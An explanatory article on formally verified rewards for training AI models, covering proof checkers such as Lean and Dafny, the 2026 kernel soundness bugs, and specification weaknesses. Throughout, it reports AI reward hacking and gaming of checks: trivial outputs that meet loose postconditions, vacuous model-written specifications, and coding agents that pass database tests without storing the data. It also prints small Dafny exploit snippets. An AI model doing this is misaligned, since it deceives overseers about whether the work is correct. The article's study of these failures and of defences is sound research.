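# Can formally checked rewards extend beyond mathematics and verified code?

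## What a formally checked reward is

In reinforcement learning, an AI model produces several outputs for a task, a scoring procedure gives each output a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. This improves whatever the score measures, which may differ from what the designers intended. For example, a coding model rewarded for passing tests may learn to recognise the test inputs and print stored answers. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for earning reward in a way the designers did not want.

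One response is to make the score very hard to game. A formal reward is a training reward that a model earns only when a proof checker accepts a proof that the output meets a precisely written requirement. A proof checker is a program that examines every step of a logical argument. Training with formal rewards is one kind of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program, rather than a learned judge, computes the reward by matching answers, running tests or checking proofs.

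### Proof checkers and specifications

Mathematicians leave out steps of a proof that any colleague could fill in, but a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq allows no gaps. Its users write the statement and the proof in a formal language, and the software checks each inference. It accepts a proof only if the proof passes the checks of the kernel, a small core of the program. Mistakes made outside the kernel, including by an AI model that searched for the proof, therefore do no harm. Finding a proof can take an enormous search, while checking one takes little computation. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark (2025) says 300 lines of Python are enough for a checker.

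*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) contrasts proof assistants with a second group of tools, languages such as Dafny and Verus, which attach proofs to ordinary code and hand the routine logic to an automatic solver. The programmer writes a precondition (what the inputs must satisfy) and a postcondition (what must then hold of the result), and adds hints where the solver gets stuck. The automation makes proofs quicker to write but limits what they can express. A pass from Verus, which verifies Rust programs, is also a solver's verdict that nobody can recheck outside Verus, whereas anyone can recheck a Lean proof from the file alone, as Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*.

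The specification is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what an output must satisfy. In mathematics it is the theorem statement, and for a program it is the precondition and postcondition.

### The definition, and what training adds to it

Take a task x with specification φ, and let y be the model's output. The formal reward is

r(x, y) = 1 if the checker accepts a proof that y meets φ, and 0 otherwise.

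In theorem proving, the output is the proof. In vericoding, the model writes a program and a machine-checked proof that the program meets a given specification, and it receives a reward of 1 only if it produces both.

A correct program with an unfinished proof receives a reward of 0, the same as a program that does not compile. This causes problems in training. A common algorithm samples a group of attempts at one task and credits each attempt with its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If every attempt scores 0, they all get the same credit, however close each came to succeeding, and the model learns nothing from that task.

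Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, compared a 1-or-0 reward with a graded one. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model on Dafny tasks that required both code and proof. Before training, the model succeeded on 66.1% of held-out tasks. The 1-or-0 reward raised this to 71.0%. The graded reward, which gave partial credit for each obligation the verifier could discharge and a large bonus for a complete proof, raised it to 93.5%. When the code was given and the model only had to write the proof, the two rewards produced similar results, at 75.2% and 76.7%. So partial credit matters most where complete successes are rare, but it also rewards some outputs that nobody has proved correct.

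The same experiment needed checks in addition to the verifier, because a model can get a program accepted by weakening the postcondition until it is trivial or by inserting an assumption that the solver accepts without proof. Ma, Zhang and colleagues compared the submitted specification with the original and searched each proof for unproved assumptions. They set the penalties so that either trick scored below an honest partial attempt. The definition above assumes that φ stays fixed and that a proof has no added assumptions.

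### How other rewards fall short

Most RLVR uses less demanding checks than proofs, and much other training relies on learned judges. The table shows where each kind of reward can go wrong.

| Reward | Where the score comes from | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matching | A program compares the final answer with a stored one | Bad reasoning that lands on the right answer; right answers in an unexpected form |
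| Unit tests | A program runs the code on chosen inputs | Errors on every input outside the tests |
| Model-scored rubric | A language model grades the output against a list of criteria | Faults absent from the list; false claims that persuade the grader |
| Learned reward model | A network trained on human judgements predicts a score | Anything the network misjudges, which training then seeks out |
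| Formal reward | A checker accepts or rejects a proof | Anything the specification leaves out; good outputs without a finished proof |

In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote formal specifications for 500 real bug reports from Python projects and examined the fixes that Claude Opus 4.8 proposed. About a quarter of the fixes that passed every hidden test still failed on some other input. A proof would have ruled out those failures because it covers every input the specification allows. But someone has to write the specification, and with a formal reward, most of the risk of rewarding incorrect code comes from mistakes in it.

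### A sorting specification that an empty list satisfies

Suppose the task is to sort a list of numbers, and the specification requires only that no number in the output be larger than a number after it. Given the input [3, 1, 2], the output [1, 2, 3] qualifies, but so does the empty list, because it has no numbers to be out of order. A one-line program that always returns the empty list therefore meets the specification on every input. Proving this is far easier than proving that a real sorting algorithm meets the specification, so a training process that rewards accepted proofs is likely to find the one-line program.

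A second clause fixes this by requiring the output to contain the same elements as the input, with the same number of copies of each. If the clause ignored repetition, [1, 3] would be an acceptable answer to [3, 1, 3]. With both clauses, each list of numbers has exactly one acceptable output.

Let S be the set of outputs that meet φ, and W the set of outputs that people want. Under the first specification, S contained the empty list and W did not. A model can exploit any output in S but outside W. This is specification hacking, which means meeting the written specification while failing the task it was meant to describe. Outputs in W but outside S also cause a problem, because they go unrewarded. If the specification had required each number to be strictly larger than the one before, no correct sorting of [3, 1, 3] would qualify, and a model that sorted the list correctly would get no reward.

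A specification is complete when S and W coincide. A partial specification covers only some of the requirements, but it can still be useful. For example, a proof that a program never reads memory it should not is useful even if the program computes the wrong thing. When a partial specification is the sole reward, though, it does not constrain the rest of the program's behaviour.

Loose specifications are common even in published benchmarks. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) calls a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for each permitted input, and weak if it allows more than one for some input. In one case, a program computes how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. The specification required only that the answer be at least zero, so a program that always returns 0 passes. For a ladder whose one rung is at height 463, with steps of at most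 1, the original program returns 462. The benchmark VeriEquivBench had labelled this specification strong. *DafnyCert* found weak specifications in 70.2% of the benchmark's single-method files with that label.

Strength in this sense is a helpful test, but it is not the same as S = W. A specification can be strong enough to accept only one answer, and that answer can still be wrong. Weakness may also be harmless. For example, when a program sorts employees by age, two people of the same age can appear in either order, and both outputs belong in W.

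### Machine-checked mathematics

Mathematics suits formal rewards because a statement is usually far shorter than its proof, and almost any valid proof of the right statement is acceptable. Once the statement is right, S and W nearly coincide. Tan describes how DeepSeek-Prover and Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned from Lean's proof checks without human labels. AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

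The results of 2026 are much larger. In September Anthropic published the first complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in 1995, so the new work was to put a proof into a form that Lean could check. Claude agents did this in 11 days, largely on their own, using 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of Lean. According to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University lab whose members helped build the platform the agents used, the proof is more than five times the size of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

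On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper for human readers (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that experts had vetted the formal statement, that the code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accepted the proof. Nobody yet understands the whole argument, so if mathematicians want insight as well as truth, W is narrower than S even here.

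Both results show how much a checker can verify. They are weaker evidence about training, because a general-purpose research model wrote the Fermat proof, and it is unclear how much formal rewards contributed to its skill.

Humans still have to get the statement right. The Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. For that specification S is empty, and no proof of the real theorem would be rewarded. The post also looks at the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had not claimed that the code did, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed so.

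### Vericoding rates by language

In his 2025 talk, Tegmark gave vericoding success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. These figures come from *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) and appear to count a task as solved if any tested model solved it, which raises the rates. On one subset of 157 tasks in the same paper, the best single model solved 76.4% in Dafny, while the models together solved 87.3%.

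Those figures are now out of date, though no single test replaces them. In Dafny, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote code and proof for 97.6% of the held-out tasks that Ma, Zhang and colleagues used. For Rust, the change is clearest on VeriContest, a set of 1,007 competition problems. When the benchmark appeared in May 2026, the best model, GPT-5.5, proved 13.95% of given programs correct on its first attempt. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had proved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs in a test by Serbanuta and colleagues, which allowed up to ten attempts with feedback. In their earlier main run, they translated all 1,007 programs into Lean, and the model proved every one correct at a median cost of $1.20 per proof. The team was testing its own tool, but Lean's kernel checked the proofs and the theorem statements stayed fixed.

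These numbers do not form a clean trend because the runs differ in three ways. The VeriContest runs supplied the code and required only proofs, which is only part of vericoding. Some runs allowed repeated attempts with feedback, which is easier than a single try. The Dafny programs and Verus proofs are also public, so newer models may have been trained on some of the answers. This last concern does not apply to the Lean run, for which no earlier proofs existed.

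*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), the closest repeat of the 2025 Lean test, gives contrary evidence. It reran part of the test in May and found a best score of 24.6%, for GPT-5.4. But it switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so the result is a poor guide to what frontier models can do. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) found that coding agents with no special tools solved between 93 and 100 of a different set of 100 Lean software proofs.

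Whole systems are harder. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write the code and proofs for 43 Lean repositories, most adapted from widely used Python libraries. The best agent finished 27. Its failures were concentrated in properties that span several modules, where an agent has to prove reusable lemmas before it can complete the main proof. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) covers real systems whose designs are written in TLA+, a language for describing how a system may behave over time. An agent had to prove each target property or refute it with a counterexample, and GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded on 44.3% within three tries.

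| Language | Reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | What the model supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 97.6% (Ma, Zhang and colleagues) | Code and proof |
| Rust with Verus | 44% | 49 of the 50 longest (Serbanuta and colleagues) | Proof only |
| Lean, single problems | 27% | All 1,007 (Serbanuta and colleagues) | Proof only |
| Lean, whole repositories | – | 27 of 43 (Ye and colleagues) | Code and proof |
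| TLA+ system designs | – | 44.3% (*TLAPS-Bench*) | Proof or counterexample |

Proof is largely no longer the obstacle for small programs that already have a specification. Factors other than the proof itself increasingly limit formal rewards.

### Three conditions, and two views of how far they reach

A formal reward is reliable only if three conditions hold. The checker must be sound, meaning that it never accepts a false proof. Lean's kernel has had at least one bug that let it do so. The specification must be faithful, so that S stays close to W. In Tan's Dafny training runs, models learned to exploit unfaithful specifications. Finally, the formal model must match the world, because people care about the thing itself and a proof covers only a mathematical description of it.

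The last condition is already a problem in ordinary software. The proofs in *SWE-Proof* cover a formal counterpart of each Python fix, with axioms in place of the existing functions that the fix calls. Ma, Mikek and colleagues compared the counterpart with the real code on at least 100,000 generated inputs per case, which is strong testing but doesn't prove that the two match. The gap between the formal description and the real thing is wider for a power grid or a patient. Guaranteed Safe AI, a research programme that aims to prove AI systems safe in the physical world, depends on a world model, which is a formal description of how a physical or social system behaves.

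Optimists expect the same AI progress that made proofs easier to produce to make these conditions easier to meet. Tegmark wants powerful neural networks to write verified software for people to use in place of the networks, and he expects that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge that can move into such software. If he is right, formal rewards could support trustworthy training for much of what AI systems do.

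Sceptics argue that proofs were never the main difficulty. Formal rewards need tasks with clear criteria for success, but much valuable work, including much of the research needed to make AI safe, is fuzzy, meaning that competent experts can disagree about whether a result is good. On this view, formal rewards will make models much better at mathematics and verified code but will not provide a way to grade the tasks that matter most for alignment.

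## How reliable the proof checker is when a model searches for its errors

People proving ordinary theorems rarely run into soundness bugs, which let a checker accept a false proof, because they have no reason to write the odd constructions that trigger them. But a model trained with a reward for every accepted proof gets the same reward for exploiting a bug as for a valid argument. *Validating a Lean Proof*, a section of the official Lean Language Reference, therefore classes unreviewed AI-written proofs as "malicious", along with code written to trick the checker.

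### What an accepted proof rests on

Lean turns everything its users write into terms of a small kernel language. The kernel works out the type of each term, decides when two expressions count as equal, and checks declarations of inductive types, which are types built from stated cases (a natural number is either zero or the successor of another). *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that isolating the kernel lets people extract a finished proof and check it without trusting the much larger system that produced it.

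The kernel also has to run without interference. A Lean file can contain metaprograms, which are code that runs while Lean builds the proof. They can do anything an ordinary program can, including tampering with a kernel in the same process.

The axioms also need checking, because anything can be proved from a false one. Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. Three axioms are standard and harmless. Unfinished proofs and any assumptions the author quietly added show up as extra axioms.

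The compiler matters only if a proof uses native evaluation, in which Lean compiles a calculation, runs it and takes the result as an axiom. This is fast, but any disagreement between the compiled code and the logic can make a false theorem provable. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes such a case, which the security company found while trying out a code-review tool with GPT-5.6. One string function gave different answers in the logic and in compiled code, and the company used that contradiction to derive Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The error was not in the kernel, and the axiom list showed the extra assumption.

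Solver-based tools such as Dafny require more trust. Dafny translates a program and its specification into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver, which reports whether a counterexample exists. Both the translation and the solver have to be right, and a solver is a large program with special procedures for many kinds of data. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* reports a misplaced overflow check in a solver popular for verifying cryptographic programs. The bug could have invalidated the verification of those programs.

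Lean also has automatic proof search, but its kernel checks the result. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists a bug that could make one search procedure treat equal values as different. In one case the bug led to a bad proof, which the kernel rejected. A comparable solver error in Dafny could earn a reward.

### The errors of 2026

Two Lean tools are meant to stop false proofs that get past the ordinary check. The first is comparator, which works like this:

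1. Someone trusted writes a challenge file containing the theorem statement, with a gap where the proof belongs.
2. The model submits a file with the gap filled in.
3. Comparator builds that file in a sandbox, exports the finished proof as plain data, and has it checked outside the sandbox, where the submitted code cannot interfere.
4. It accepts the proof only if the statement and all its definitions match the challenge, every configured kernel accepts, and the proof uses only permitted axioms.

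The second tool is nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. People can run it alone or as one of comparator's kernels.

The year's first large batch of errors was in Rocq, where people working with Claude Opus 4.6 found seven soundness bugs in March. Comparator and nanoda could not have helped because they read only Lean proofs.

Patrick Hulin found a bug in Lean's kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) announced the fix on 22 July. The exploit needed a metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel, so it did not affect Comparator, which keeps the two separate. The same separation protects any checker that reads an exported proof.

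The next bug was more serious. Lean's kernel failed to check certain arguments in nested inductive types. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the "disproof" to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it as issue 14576. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour and released version 4.32.2 the same day. The exploit still worked after export, so comparator did not catch it when the official kernel was its only checker.

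The false proof also passed a week-old copy of nanoda, because that copy had a different bug, which Bailey's project had fixed about a week before Gopinathan's report (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). An up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, was therefore correct that nanoda had missed the error as well, and *Lean 4.32.2* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026) is also correct that nanoda does not have the bug.

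Lean 4.33.0, released on 10 August, fixed three more confirmed soundness bugs, one of which affected comparator users unless they also ran a checker such as nanoda. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) reported more kernel fixes on 21 August and urged everyone to upgrade. In September, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) reported fixes for three soundness issues found in adversarial testing with AI.

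Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, from a public collection of tests for Lean checkers, records another error from this period. Several official kernels, including the one in version 4.33.0, accepted a proof of a contradiction because of a fault in how they handled recursion. They accepted it again when they rechecked the exported proof, but the checker Nanoda rejects it.

| Error | Comparator with the official kernel alone | Comparator with an up-to-date nanoda added |
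|---|---|---|
| Seven Rocq bugs, March | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Same-process bug, fixed 22 July | Protected | Protected |
| Collatz "disproof", fixed 28 July | Exposed | Protected |
| Comparator-affecting bug fixed in 4.33.0, 10 August | Exposed | Protected |
| Recursion fault, still present in 4.33.0 | Exposed | Protected |
| Compiler mismatch, published September | Protected by the axiom check | Protected by the axiom check |

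### Running several kernels

The table supports using a second checker, but the Collatz episode shows that a false proof can get past two checkers even if they don't share a bug. Kumar's proof put a faulty expression in a place that the official kernel didn't check. Old nanoda did check that place, but it failed to check one name inside the expression and so accepted the expression.

Multiplying failure rates is therefore misleading when a model searches for errors. If two checkers each wrongly accepted one invalid proof in 100,000, and their errors were independent, both would accept one in ten billion. That calculation works for accidental errors, but a model that can study both programs can design a proof to fool both. The difficulty is then finding a bug in each and exploiting them in the same proof. Kumar thought it a coincidence that the nanoda bug had been reported so recently, but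 could not rule out that the model had seen the report.

Checkers can also share errors when part of one is ported from another. Lean4lean, a partly verified checker written in Lean, had the Collatz bug because its treatment of inductive types was ported from the official checker.

Paulson, a veteran of the rival proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that independent checkers are worthwhile. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He would rather keep the kernel smaller, and the 2026 bugs partly support this view, since several were in the complicated machinery for inductive types. The lack of known cases is a weaker argument when applied to training. The false proofs in the table came from people looking for bugs, so they aren't examples of an independent checker catching an error in normal use, but they show that an up-to-date one would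 have withheld the reward.

*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes Lean 4.35.0, which includes four extra kernels and a mode that runs them all. One of these kernels, con-leche, comes with a proof that whatever it accepts has a model in set theory. Its checking algorithm therefore cannot accept a contradiction if set theory is consistent. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under Joachim Breitner's close supervision.

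The official kernel checked that proof, which is slightly circular, although other kernels can recheck it. Con-leche also depends on Lean's compiler and runtime. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. An error in Lean's compiler is unlikely to occur in Rust's as well.

These checks need not slow training down much. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes fewer instructions than the official kernel. We still have to trust Lean's logic, comparator's code and the sandbox, and that no bug or combination of bugs lets the same invalid proof past every kernel.

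Fixing a proof checker quickly helps less in training than in mathematics, because a patch stops later false proofs but doesn't undo what the model learned from earlier ones. A training team would have to store all rewarded proofs, recheck them with the new kernels, and go back to an earlier copy of the model if a proof it had learned from turned out to be false.

### What a rare error does to a training run

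Even a small training run, such as one that the next section describes, can make about 200,000 calls to the verifier. Suppose that nearly all of those calls carry invalid proofs and that the checker wrongly accepts 1 in 100,000 of them. The expected number of wrongly rewarded outputs is

200,000 × 1/100,000 = 2.

The chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻², or about 86%. This error rate is illustrative, since nobody has measured the real one.

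Two bad rewards among many thousands of good ones may do nothing noticeable. It depends on the tasks they come from. Let s be the share of attempts at a task that are valid proofs, and p the share of invalid proofs that the checker accepts. The fraction of rewards that are false is then

(1 − s)p / (s + (1 − s)p).

Suppose p, the chance that the checker accepts an incorrect proof, is 1 in 100,000. On a task that the model solves half the time, about one reward in 100,000 is false. If the model solves the task once in 10,000 attempts, about one reward in eleven is false. On an impossible task, every reward comes from a checker error, however small p is.

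The training algorithm then magnifies the error. Under the group scoring described earlier, a success gets more credit when successes are rarer in its group. If a model makes 16 attempts at an impossible task and the checker wrongly accepts one, that attempt gets a credit of √15, about 3.9. A valid proof in a group where half the attempts succeed gets 1. The false proof is reinforced nearly four times as strongly, and its group contains no valid proof that could be reinforced as well.

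The error rate also would not stay at 1 in 100,000. Given enough time and memory, a checker returns the same verdict on the same proof every time, so its errors are not random. The rate measures how often the current model happens to hit a bug, and rewarding the model for hitting bugs makes it do so more often. If 1% of the 200,000 calls were for impossible tasks, and the model learned to use the bug on all of them, the number of false rewards would rise from 2 to 2,000.

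Impossible tasks, the most dangerous kind, are easy to create by accident. One example is the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem in the previous section, which didn't exclude zero. Designers can remove many of these tasks by also trying to prove each statement's negation. They could also plant a few statements known to be false and stop the run if the checker ever accepts one, since that would reveal an error in the checker.

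So far the danger is mostly theoretical. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked to, and he dismisses apparent cases as publicity stunts. That is reassuring about agents in use, but less so about training, where a model doesn't need to intend to cheat, only to hit a bug once by chance and be rewarded for it.

### What "near-unhackable" can fairly mean

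Given the bugs people found in one summer, a single kernel running in the same process as the model's code does not deserve the label. The label is fair if the statement is fixed in advance, the proof is checked in isolation, only standard axioms are allowed, and several up-to-date kernels must agree. None of the Lean exploits described above would have earned a reward under those conditions, but those are only the bugs that people found in a few months of hard searching. The conditions also offer no protection if the statement itself is wrong.

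Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician behind Xena, also thinks that Lean code doesn't guarantee a paper's correctness, but that soundness bugs don't make the code worthless. The first test he proposes for AI-written Lean code is whether the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper. A Lean expert can usually tell by reading the statement, though some statements rest on thousands of lines of definitions.

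The second is whether the code compiles, which can be hard to establish. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he ran the code in a sandbox in case it did something harmful, and his machine soon ran out of memory. He told the company he could not vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled on it.

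Compiling is still not enough for code from an untrusted source. The Lean manual recommends listing the axioms and then running comparator with several kernels. A training system can automate all of these checks except Buzzard's first test. Comparator can confirm that the model proved the statement in the challenge file, but not that the statement expresses what its author meant.

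## How models exploit specifications that leave something out

Tan's MIT thesis shows what can happen when a model is trained on a specification that doesn't fully capture what its author meant. Tan trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on programming problems from the APPS collection that had been translated into Dafny for the vericoding benchmark. Each task included an English description, a formal contract (the precondition and postcondition), sometimes a few helper functions, and a method with an empty body for the model to fill in.

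### A reward that rose from 0.022 to 0.581

The model made eight attempts at each task. Dafny first tried to build each program, which catches errors of syntax and type, and then tried to verify it. The reward had three levels:

- 1 if the program built and verified
- 0.1 if it built but did not verify
- 0 if it did not build, or if it failed a check against cheating

The checks against cheating compared the contract in the finished program with the original contract. They also searched for the commands `assume false`, which lets Dafny prove anything, and `{:verify false}`, which makes Dafny skip the proof.

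The run made about 199,662 verifier calls. On 265 held-out tasks, the average reward rose from 0.022 before training to a peak of 0.581 at step 430. By step 500 it had fallen to 0.539, while the reward on training tasks had climbed to 0.752, a sign of overfitting. Programs that built but failed verification also earned some reward, so the share of held-out tasks verified at the peak was between 53%, if every other program built, and 58%, if none did. The model could prove almost nothing before training, and it seemed to have learned to write verified code for more than half the tasks.

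### What the model had learned

Tan then read some of the programs. The ones that verified were mostly very short, and the model soon settled on nearly the same output for a task at every checkpoint. For a task called Cowbell Packing, the postcondition required only that the result not be negative, and this was enough for full reward:

```
ensures result >= 0
{
  result := 0;
}
```

In another task, the model had to work out how much of an a-by-b farm remained. The task included a helper function that computed exactly that, and the postcondition referred to it. The model called the function:

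```
function RemainingFarmArea(a: int, b: int): int
{ a * b - a - b + 1 }

ensures result == RemainingFarmArea(a, b)
{
  result := RemainingFarmArea(a, b);
}
```

Both programs pass the checks against cheating because they don't change the contract or switch anything off. Tan also defines a "hack rate", the share of verified programs that change the contract or use a forbidden command. Both would count as honest successes on that measure.

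These are different kinds of failure, though. The cowbell program is specification hacking in the plain sense, because it is in S, the set of outputs that meet the specification, but gives wrong answers and so falls outside W, the set that people want. The farm program is correct on every input and would satisfy someone who just wanted working code, but rewarding it teaches the model nothing about devising algorithms. Dafny lets an author mark a function as "ghost", so that only specifications and proofs can use it, but the model could still copy the formula from the function. For a task this simple, the specification more or less is the answer. Sorting is a better training task in this respect, since requiring a list to be in order doesn't reveal how to sort it.

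Tan saw a weaker pattern as well, in which the model drifted towards templates that reliably built and so collected the 0.1.

This diagnosis is based on the five validation tasks whose outputs the run logged at each checkpoint. Those outputs show that the exploits happened and earned reward, but not how much of the 0.581 came from them.

### Filtering the tasks

Tan next had Claude Opus 4.5 score all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the vericoding benchmark from 0 to 3 on how faithfully the contract matched the description, how much of the answer the contract leaked, and how hard the task was. Tan kept the 1,149 tasks that scored at least 2 for faithfulness and at least 1 for difficulty, and whose contracts leaked little or none of the answer. APPS lost a larger share of its tasks than any other source, going from 677 to 196.

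The filter also removed tasks that were merely easy, so 71% is not the share of APPS contracts that were faulty. Dafny still computes every reward, but the filter reintroduces a learned judge because a language model selects the tasks that can give rewards.

On the filtered tasks, the 7B model's held-out reward rose from 0.003 to a best of 0.247 and then fell to 0.097 by the end of the run. The reward on training tasks fell too, so overfitting doesn't explain the drop. Tan's explanation for the weaker learning is that the new tasks gave the algorithm less to work with. It learns from a task only when the eight attempts receive different rewards. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and we ignore the 0.1 for building, the chance of a mixed group is

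1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

This is about 99% when the model succeeds half the time and about 8% when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts. Loose contracts had supplied many easy successes, so removing them made the reward more faithful but left the model with less to learn from.

The thesis abstract reports that multi-turn training on the filtered tasks raised the verified pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%, but the two numbers come from different models and measure different things. The 9.7% is the 7B model's final reward for a single attempt, on the scale that gives 0.1 to a program that builds, so a model could score 0.097 without producing a single verified program. The 31.1% is the share of tasks for which Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, produced a verified program within four attempts, with Dafny's error messages available after each failure. Tan acknowledges in the body of the thesis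 that the model, the training software, the reward and the number of attempts all changed together.

In the multi-turn run, the 30B model verified 5.4% of held-out tasks before training, 32.5% at its best checkpoint and 31.1% at the end. This large gain did not come from learning to repair failed proofs. Of 320 logged validation episodes, 90 ended in a verified program, and in 87 of those the first attempt had succeeded. In the training logs, in more than half of the episodes that began with a failure, the model ended up making empty or nearly empty edits.

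### Rewarding stronger specifications

In Tan's experiments, the model wrote a program for a fixed contract. In the Veri-Code Team's *Re:Form* (2025), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, the model instead receives a Dafny program and writes its specification. This makes exploitation even easier because the model determines what has to be proved.

When rewarded only for syntax and verification, the models wrote postconditions that hold whatever the program does, such as `"abc" == "abc"` or a real condition with `|| true` ("or true") attached. In one example, a program searches an n-by-n grid for the letter p and returns its position, but the model's postcondition required only that each coordinate be at least −1 and less than n.

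The team therefore added a "subset reward" for specifications at least as strong as a reference. Write P for a precondition and Q for a postcondition. Dafny has to prove two implications:

1. P(reference) ⇒ P(new). The new specification must allow every input that the reference allows.
2. P(reference) ⇒ (Q(new) ⇒ Q(reference)). On those inputs, any result that meets the new postcondition must also meet the reference one.

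The first condition matters because a model could otherwise write a precondition that no input satisfies, after which every postcondition holds trivially.

| Model and training | Verified | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, before reinforcement learning | 33.6% | 18.0% |
| 0.5B, verification reward | 92.8% | 20.7% |
| 0.5B, subset reward added | 65.8% | 30.1% |
| 14B, before reinforcement learning | 62.9% | 34.2% |
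| 14B, verification reward | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| 14B, subset reward added | 85.9% | 55.3% |

The problem is clearest in the smallest model, where training with verification reward alone raised the share of programs verified from a third to 92.8%, level with a model 28 times its size, but hardly changed the share of strong specifications. The two models would have looked equally good if judged only by their verification rates.

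The subset reward clearly helps, but its standard is only as good as the reference specifications. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote those, and Dafny confirmed only that they were true of the code, not that they were complete. Even the strongest true specification would describe what the program does, including any bugs.

Judging a specification's strength by eye is also risky. For the grid search, *Re:Form* presents a specification from the subset-reward model as strictly stronger than the reference. That specification has one clause for when both coordinates are −1 and another for when neither is. An answer of (−1, 3) falls under neither clause, so the published specification accepts it, but the reference rejects it.

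### A database that did not store its data

Agents find the same kind of gap when tests replace proofs. In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build key-value stores, simple databases that save a value under a key and return it on request. After about a dozen rounds without progress, one design became around six times faster. A surprised reviewer read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that handled reads.

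The benchmark used a fixed rule to generate each test value from its key and a small seed. The agent's database stored only a 16-byte seed for each key and recalculated the value on every read. The recalculated values were always correct, so the database passed its correctness tests without storing them.

Requiring a proof that every read returns the last value written could have stopped this if the proof had to cover all possible values, because 16 bytes cannot encode arbitrary longer data. But if the formal model had assumed that values follow the benchmark's rule, the proof would have succeeded. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, call the missing storage requirement a "requirement gap" and the predictable values a "model gap". They argue that a proof closes neither, because it takes the requirements and assumptions as given. For this database,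 Liu and colleagues recommend putting hidden randomness in the test values and checking that data survive a restart.

Database Architects' blog post *Next-Level Benchmarking Overfitting* (2026) discusses GenDB-V, an AI-generated database whose makers describe it as fully verified and report speeds 22 to 61 times those of the established systems Umbra and DuckDB. Umbra runs the benchmark's 22 queries in about 540 milliseconds, and just reading the data from memory takes about 280, so no ordinary query engine could be 22 times faster. The AI agents that wrote GenDB-V had built special data structures in advance for most of the queries. In another mode, without those structures, they hard-coded the row where the benchmark's data generator places each customer and order. The code checks that the data fit this pattern, so the answers can be correct and the proofs valid. But the agents were optimising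 for speed, and a proof that the answers are correct doesn't restrict how the agents achieve that speed.

Whether such a trick counts as cheating depends on what people want. One of Liu and colleagues' agents skipped the usual hashing step and used each key directly as a position in an array, which worked because the keys in that test were closely packed whole numbers. If a customer's keys will always look like that, the team would write it into the specification, making W larger, and accept the same program as legitimate specialisation.

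### Reward design moves into the specification

A sound checker guarantees that every rewarded output meets the specification. It cannot distinguish the outputs we want from others that also meet the specification, so training favours whichever of them the model finds most easily. Suppose a model finds a shortcut in 20% of its attempts and a real solution in 2%. Ten of every eleven rewards then go to the shortcut, and training makes it even more common. A postcondition that accepts the number 0 every time is a much bigger problem than a kernel bug that wrongly accepts one proof in 100,000.

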